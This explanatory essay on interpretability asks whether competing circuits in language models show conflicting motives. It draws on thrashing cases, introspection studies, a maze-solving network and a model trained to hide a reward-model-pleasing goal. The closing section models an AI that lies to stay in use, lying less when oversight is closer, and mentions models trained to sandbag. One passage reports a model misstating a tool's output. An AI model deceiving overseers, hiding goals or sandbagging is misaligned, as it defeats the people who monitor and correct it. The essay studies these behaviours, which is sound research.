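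This looked like deception at first, because Anthropic found active deception-related features. The attribution graph pointed to a more innocent explanation. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and an "ends in 91" feature was active there. When it wrote its report, it attended to both this earlier result and an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output, but more strongly to the earlier result.

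The deception features became active only after the model had written 491, so they cannot have caused that answer. Anthropic interprets their activation as the model detecting the discrepancy afterwards. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it produced questions such as "hmm, are you sure?", which supports this interpretation.

The model's statement about the tool was false, although its arithmetic was right. Competition between pathways can produce a false statement without a plan to deceive, as with the paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed to Karpathy. A lie-detection probe that reads activations after the reply could therefore flag this statement even though the model produced it without such a plan.

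### Thrashing in a later model

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that thrashing recurred during that model's training, in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered and completed the task, but occasionally it gave up trying to avoid the wrong answer and returned an empty result.

In one newer case, the model kept writing "81.0 mW" although it had worked out that the answer was 405 or 810 mW. In another, it repeatedly wrote "UseFieldNameByDefault" when trying to write the variable name "UseDefaultIfEmpty". Because of these cases, Anthropic no longer attributes all thrashing to a wrong label, and suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause it.

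If so, thrashing resembles the pressure to continue a half-finished answer. Rewarding a wrong answer is one way to create that pressure. But Anthropic identifies no training signal for the variable name comparable to the label of 48, so the origin of the rival pathway is less certain in that case.

### Do emotion-related features measure conflict?

Opus 4.6's text sounds distressed during thrashing, and Anthropic looked for matching features. A feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing. A feature for apologetic remarks about misspeaking or mistyping was active in many of these transcripts, and one for frustration was active in some.

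The panic feature is a poor detector of conflict, because it was also active in many long chains of thought without any visible distress. Anthropic estimates that it was active for relevant reasons in about 0.5% of reinforcement-learning episodes. From the Mythos Preview figures, thrashing in Opus 4.6 occurred in about

0.01% / 0.3 ≈ 0.03%

of transcripts. Even if the panic feature was active in every one of these, only about one in fifteen of the episodes with panic would have involved thrashing. The estimate is rough, but the panic feature was clearly much more common than the behaviour.

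Anthropic tracked Mythos Preview's activity along directions for emotion concepts over time and averaged the results over 40 examples of thrashing. Activity along directions such as "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing, and returned to normal when the model recovered. Activity along the "safe", "content" and "calm" directions showed the reverse pattern. The timing suggests that these changes were a response to the error more than a cause of it. Some of the activity may also reflect the angry words the model was writing.

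Similar signals appear when a model is stuck, even without a rival answer. Opus 4.6's frustration feature was active when every attempt to solve an integral led back to the same integral. In Mythos Preview, activity along the "desperate" direction increased over 847 attempts to use a command-line tool that returned no output. It also rose while the model tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved, and fell when the model settled for a trivial special case. These signals therefore seem to track repeated failure, whether or not pathways are competing.

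### What the model's own account is worth

Anthropic also interviewed three instances of Opus 4.6 before its release. One said that during thrashing, something "external to its reasoning" overrides what the model has worked out. It argued that if the model has experiences at all, knowing what is right and being unable to act on it could plausibly cause bad ones.

The account partly fits the measurements, because the "say 48" pathway seems to have bypassed the written calculation. But that pathway was as much a part of the network as the arithmetic, and both came from training, so "external to its reasoning" is accurate only if "reasoning" means the chain of thought.

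More importantly, the model was almost certainly commenting on a description of thrashing, so its account was probably not first-hand. The interview was a separate conversation, and the model does not carry memories between conversations. Some of the interviewed instances also had a draft of the system card. A person who read the same description could have written the same analysis.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a definition of introspection that would exclude such a report. A process counts only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one.

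The remarks Opus 4.6 made while thrashing are closer to the event, but the same objection applies. The text already contained the derivation of 24 and the repeated 48s, so the model could tell that it kept writing the wrong number just by reading its own output.

Some experiments suggest that models can detect their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added vectors for known concepts to models' activations and asked the models what they noticed. They could sometimes detect and name the concept, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. Some models could also use their earlier intentions to tell their own output from words that researchers had inserted. A similar comparison between intention and output might explain why Opus 4.6 disowned each 48, although rereading the derivation would be enough to explain it. Lindsey describes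 models' introspective ability as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a convincing test must meet two conditions. The model must not be able to pass it using cues in the input, and passing must require the model to represent its own representations, not just the task. They re-examined two kinds of experiment that had seemed to show introspection:

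- In one, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Classifiers that could see only the input did equally well.
- In the other, models had to detect tampering with their activations. They could not reliably distinguish it from changes to the input, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual without knowing where.

A wrong number straight after a correct derivation is unusual in this way. To show more than that, a model would have to report something absent from the text, such as a pull towards 48 before it had written either number. Researchers could ask two snapshots about this, one trained on the wrong label and one not. Even then, the trained snapshot might name 48 only because it was a likely output, without representing it as an unwanted influence.

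The wording of a question can also strongly affect what a model reports. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit et al., 2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied that anything had happened, although the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The information about which of nine concepts had been injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, if all nine were equally common, so even the improved reports were far from complete.

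In *LLM Introspection*, a review published on 4 December 2026, Shiller repeated existing concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that do not involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent self-access and generally undermine the case for introspection. Outsiders cannot directly test the models that are the most plausible candidates for introspection, which belong to the leading companies, so Shiller leaves it to researchers with access to show that their models are different. Opus 4.6's account could still be right, but it adds very little to the evidence from the label and the graph.

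Anthropic is also cautious about such reports. The Mythos Preview card says that the model probably lacks reliable introspective access, and attributes much of the uncertainty it expresses about its own experience to training data on that subject. The research organisation Eleos AI conducted 259 interviews with two earlier snapshots of the model and found that its beliefs about itself closely matched the constitution Anthropic uses in training, so a model that describes its inner life may be repeating what it has learned to say about itself.

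A conflict can also be missing from a model's output. Anthropic had an AI grader score about 2,400 transcripts per model for signs of "internal conflict", and Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5. The grader could assess only the transcripts. When Opus 4.6 reported 491 after a tool returned 492, two mechanisms were competing, but its output did not mention a disagreement.

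## Do circuits that inhibit one another amount to conflicting motivations?

Claude Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 when its own arithmetic gave 24, but few people would conclude that it wanted to give both answers. People are more tempted to say that Claude 3.5 Haiku wanted both to help with the bomb request and to refuse it. In each case, two pathways competed to determine the same token, so we need a reason to infer conflicting motives only in the second case.

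### The argument from competition to motive

The argument for conflicting motives runs as follows:

1. Two pathways in a model favour incompatible actions.
2. Each pathway affects what the model does.
3. Each would determine the action if the other were absent.
4. So the model wants two incompatible things.

The conclusion also needs the premise that a system wants whatever one of its parts would bring about if unopposed. That premise is false in simple cases. Suppose a house has a heater that runs below 22 degrees and a cooler that runs above 18. At 20 degrees both are running, and if we unplug either one, the other determines the temperature. Premises 1 to 3 all hold, but hardly anyone would say that the house has conflicting motivations.

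The premises often lack support. Incompatible tokens can begin the same kind of action, as in the word-puzzle case, where "However" and "I" competed after the full stop and both began a refusal. Researchers have also rarely tested premise 3 in both directions, and nobody weakened either pathway at the comma, where the evidence for rivalry was best. Removing one pathway may also change the rest of the network, as when inactive features in Llama switched on after the active ones were removed.

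### Competition and inhibition without a motive

Rivalry at the output is inevitable because probabilities must add up to one. If p(a) and p(b) are the probabilities of two tokens, raising the logit of b by a small amount δ changes the probability of a by about

−p(a) × p(b) × δ

This is negative for every pair of tokens. A pathway that promotes "big" therefore competes with one that promotes "large", although either word would serve the same purpose.

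Inhibition earlier in the network is less trivial, but it also occurs where no motive is plausible. GPT-2 small can complete a sentence such as "After John and Mary arrived, Mary gave the milk to" with "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this ability to several groups of attention heads. Some heads copy a name to the output, and others stop them from attending to the name that occurs twice. This inhibition is just a step in getting the right answer. Another group, the negative name-mover heads, works against the copying heads and makes the model less confident in its prediction.

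The paper speculates that these negative heads help the model to hedge. During training, a model's loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the copying heads give "John" a probability of 99% in sentences where "John" is right only 90% of the time, and "Mary" is the only alternative. The average loss is then

−0.9 log 0.99 − 0.1 log 0.01 ≈ 0.47

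If another head lowers the logit of "John" by 2.4, the probability of "John" falls to 90% and the average loss falls to 0.33. Training can therefore favour a component that lowers the probability of the model's best guess.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained what one such head does on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. It also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

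The head suppresses whichever word the earlier layers were about to copy, and does not consistently promote any particular outcome. If researchers remove the heads that copy a word, the suppression stops too, because there is nothing left to suppress. In the task with John and Mary, negative heads accounted for 39% of the network's compensation for such a removal. Because the copying and the suppression are not independent, this kind of ablation cannot show which would have prevailed.

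Inhibition between circuits does not by itself amount to a motive, though it may accompany one. An agent with conflicting motives would also need some way to settle between them.

### What a motive would add

We have better grounds for saying that a pathway serves a goal if it meets four further criteria:

- The model represents an outcome, and this representation helps to cause its behaviour.
- The model finds different means to the same outcome when the situation changes.
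- The goal influences behaviour across many contexts.
- The model's choice of means depends on its beliefs, so that a false belief leads to an action that would have worked if the belief were true.

The last criterion follows what the philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the belief-desire-action principle. Roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. An agent would have divided motivation only if two of its goals met the criteria and pulled towards incompatible actions.

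Language models can meet several of these criteria when the goal comes from the prompt. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lists of programming tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output encodes the next task. When they took this output from three tokens before the model began to write the code and inserted it into a separate run, they got a matching description of the task more than 90% of the time. When they inserted it into a program in a different programming language, the model carried out the same task in that language about 87% of the time. An AI judge scored the results and gave credit for partial matches.

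The encoding remained recognisable while the model wrote the code, although a transformer cannot carry a state forward for more tokens than it has layers left. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly works out its goal by comparing the instructions with what it has written so far. If refusal works in a similar way, then in the puzzle case the model would have derived its refusal again from the text when it began a new sentence after the full stop, rather than holding the refusal back until then.

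The goals in this study were instructions, so they show only a weak form of persistence. Models of this size also did not reliably keep pursuing a goal when they met obstacles, whereas we would expect an agent that cared about the result to do so.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined beliefs and goals together in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid to a goal square. Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. In some grids, the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

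The model's behaviour alone might suggest a second goal of collecting keys, but the model may instead have learned that keys tend to matter in games. We could start to distinguish these explanations by changing the key's location in the model's internal representation and seeing whether the model heads for the wrong square.

### Wanting as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationist philosophers would consider the first criterion too strict. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting a system's behaviour the intentional stance. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to language models. On this view, no particular component has to correspond to a desire, because the attribution depends on the model's behaviour as a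 whole.

An interpretationist could therefore attribute conflicting desires to a model without looking at its circuits, or see two circuits compete and still attribute only one desire. The attribution depends on whether two desires predict the model's behaviour better than one or none. By this test the puzzle case is weak evidence for two desires, because one innocuous change of wording made refusal the likely outcome at the comma.

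Critics, including DeVita in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, object that the view attributes mental states too freely. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions of it would attribute beliefs and desires to a thermometer. Dennett replies that the attribution must explain the system better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact would. This requirement rules out the thermometer, and presumably the copy-suppression head, whose behaviour we can predict from its mechanism. But *AI Wellbeing* concludes that on any viable interpretationist theory, language agents have beliefs and desires.

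The view also needs a fairly stable pattern of behaviour to interpret. Smith and colleagues consider the intentional stance useful for language models but harder to apply to them than to people or animals, because models role-play and their beliefs shift, which also makes their lies hard to label. A model may therefore appear to have two desires because it is playing two characters.

Chalmers has since proposed the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines these terms as an interpretationist defines belief and desire, but only by stipulation, leaving open whether they describe real beliefs and desires. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the quasi-agents we talk to are virtual entities, each tied to the memory of a conversation. If that is right, a model that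 pursues one goal with one user and the opposite goal with another is running two agents, and neither need have conflicting motivations.

### Wanting as a state inside the system

Other philosophers, including Jerry Fodor and Ned Block, have argued that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents that goal. This makes circuits relevant, but Chalmers's analysis indicates that identifying a circuit is usually not enough to determine a model's goals. Researchers often identify which concepts are active in a model, but they would also have to know what proposition the concepts form and what attitude the model takes to it. If the concepts "user" and "injury" are active, the model might represent that the user will be injured or that the user won't. It might believe this, suppose it or aim to bring it about.

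A "harmful request" feature can be interpreted as a belief that the request is harmful at least as well as an aim to prevent harm. A refusal feature promotes the words of a refusal, which it can do without representing any outcome. Chalmers similarly argues that a model with a feature labelled "sycophancy" can flatter people without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone the goal. Probes don't easily show whether a model has a goal. Researchers can train a probe for belief on statements they know to be true or false, but they have no independent record of what a model wants.

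A model could also have a goal that no separate component represents. Chalmers accepts that systems can have beliefs and desires without an architecture built around them, and Smith and colleagues suggest that an explicit representation may be sufficient for a belief but not necessary. A tendency spread over many weights might steer a model towards the same outcome in every conversation, and researchers looking for a goal feature would find nothing. Failing to find such a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has no goal.

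In another respect the requirement is too easy to meet. Chalmers thinks a thermostat plausibly has goals in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. In that sense the heater and the cooler have conflicting goals, and two pathways in a language model might too. But finding this kind of conflict does little to help us predict what a model will do in an untested situation. For that we need to know how the model acts on its goals, so it helps that Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine dispositions to act as well as internal representations.

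### Shard theory and the maze-solving network

Shard theory, a research programme started by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, treats internal conflict as normal. It describes an agent as a collection of shards, which are computations that past rewards have reinforced and that influence decisions in certain contexts. For example, a baby who has enjoyed juice might acquire a shard that steers it toward juice whenever a bottle is in sight. Active shards compete to influence which plans the agent chooses, but a shard need not itself be a rational agent.

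If shard theory is right, we should expect pathways that compete, and we could regard at least some of them as small motives. However, shard theorists have no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. We can divide almost any policy, even that of an agent with a single goal, into fragments that become active in different contexts. Reward had reinforced the context-dependent computation that produced the memorised 48, so that computation fits the loose definition of a shard, but saying that Opus 4.6 valued 48 would add nothing to the explanation.

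*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023) offers a more concrete case. The network has only 3.5 million parameters and isn't a language model. It learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right part of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network went to it in some mazes and to the top right corner in others. The researchers used three distances, such as the distance to the cheese from the point where the two routes part, to predict where the network would go. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

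Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere. This changed the most likely move where the routes split in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the network towards a spot where there was no cheese. This is good evidence that the network's behaviour is sensitive to its beliefs, because it acted in a way that would have reached the cheese if its representation had been correct. Moving the cheese itself still redirected the network better than any of these edits, so the network must have other mechanisms for finding it.

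The evidence for a second goal is weaker. Mini and colleagues traced circuits for seeking the cheese but not for seeking the corner. They interpret the behaviour as two goals that depend on context, but it also roughly fits a single rule of going to the cheese if it is near and to the top right otherwise.

### A model trained to have a hidden goal

The closest thing to a traced motive in a language model is the hidden goal of the model organism that recommended chocolate for soup. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), Marks and colleagues gave it 52 false beliefs about the biases of reward models, such as the belief that reward models penalise a certain construction in the programming language Kotlin, and then trained it to hide them.

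Training rewarded the model for acting on some of the supposed biases of reward models. The model also began to act more often on others it had never been rewarded for, such as a preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself, and on new biases described only in the prompt. A goal of scoring well with reward models, combined with beliefs about what they reward, would produce this pattern, but a set of separate habits would not.

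Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that, in ordinary text, was active almost only where the text discussed these biases. It was also active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the subject. Without the dialogue format, it was active for only one of the same questions and statements, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the biases. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

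This model is also a counterexample to the argument from competition. After listing some law schools, it mentioned calling 911 in 42% of samples and encouraged the user to vote in 56%. Both reminders were supposed to score well with reward models. In the attribution graph, the bias features helped activate features for each reminder, so the two continuations competed even though the same goal promoted both. Suppressing the bias features reduced the two rates to 6% and 0%.

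The evidence for a goal is good but indirect. The bias features represent what reward models supposedly like, and researchers infer the aim of pleasing them from how the model uses that information. Some of the behaviour, such as the chocolate answer, had also become largely a habit. The study traced only one goal, and researchers have not identified a second goal in this model, such as being honest with the user, that competed with it.

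### How the cases compare

The table applies the four criteria to the main cases. Each row scores the pathway in the first column, and the last column gives the pathway it competes with.

| Pathway | Represents an outcome | Varies its means | Persists across contexts | Depends on beliefs | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in the word puzzle, delayed to the next sentence (Lindsey and colleagues) | Harm, but no aim shown | Partly | Yes | Partly | Continuing the text |
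| "Can't answer" default, which familiar names inhibit (Lindsey and colleagues) | Not shown | Not tested | Yes | Partly | Giving an answer |
| Refusal that a forced opening displaces (Kwon) | Harm, but no aim shown | Not tested | Weakly | Partly | Text prediction, also found in base models |
| Refusal that multiple-choice format weakens (Epifantsev and colleagues) | Not shown | Not tested | Weakly | Not tested | Choosing a letter |
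| Refusal feature that makes right answers wrong (Goel and colleagues) | Harm, but no aim shown | Not tested | Partly | Yes | Retrieving the answer |
| Lying on instruction (Huan and colleagues) | The instruction | Partly | No | Partly | No truthful rival shown |
| Memorised 48 during answer thrashing (Anthropic) | No | No | No | No | Written arithmetic |
| Suppression of copied words (McDougall and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | No | Copying |
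| Seeking the cheese (Mini and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Seeking the corner, known only from behaviour |
| Pleasing reward models (Lindsey and colleagues) | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | None traced |

These scores are judgements, and many of the gaps exist because researchers were testing something else. Even so, no case has two competing pathways that both meet all four criteria. The two pathways that come closest are one in a maze-solving network and one in a model that researchers deliberately gave a goal.

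Among the pathways from ordinary training, refusal is the strongest candidate for a motive. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses harmful requests on many subjects, and the refusal depends on how the model represents the request. The model can also express caution in several ways, although the safety announcement and the capitalised warning about bleach appeared only when researchers suppressed some of its features. But we lack evidence that the model refuses as a means to a further goal. A model that aimed to prevent harm should help when refusing would clearly cause more harm than answering, whereas one that had only learned to refuse dangerous-looking requests would still refuse.

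In the puzzle case, the competing tendency to continue a text is a much weaker candidate for a motivation, because it supports whichever response has begun and also appears in base models.

### One policy or two goals in strategic deception

Suppose researchers find a truthful pathway that loses to a deceptive one while a model lies. They might conclude that part of the model wants to be honest, but the same contest can arise in a model with a single goal. Imagine a model that cares only about remaining in use. It lies when the expected gain outweighs the risk of detection:

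log-odds of lying = gain − risk

With a gain of 3 and a risk of 2, the model lies 73% of the time. If closer oversight raises the risk to 5, it lies 12% of the time. An attribution graph would show one pathway that promotes the lie and another that opposes it, but both would serve the same goal. If nobody could check, the opposing pathway would be inactive and the model would lie 95% of the time. Developers who mistook that pathway for honesty would expect the model to stay truthful in that case.

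Suppressing the truth can also be a step in carrying out one policy, as it was in the models trained to sandbag.

Two real goals don't have to make a policy inconsistent. Someone who values both money and free time can choose between jobs consistently by trading one off against the other at a steady rate. A model could weigh honesty against another goal in the same way, and its lies would then be predictable even though it had a motive not to tell them.

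A model with conflicting goals might also show no competing pathways. Its goals could be active in different contexts and never in the same forward pass. It could resolve the conflict in its written reasoning before it starts to answer. One goal could also inhibit the other completely, which an attribution graph would not show. If researchers trace a lie and find no truthful pathway, the model may still have a goal of being honest that affects its behavior elsewhere.
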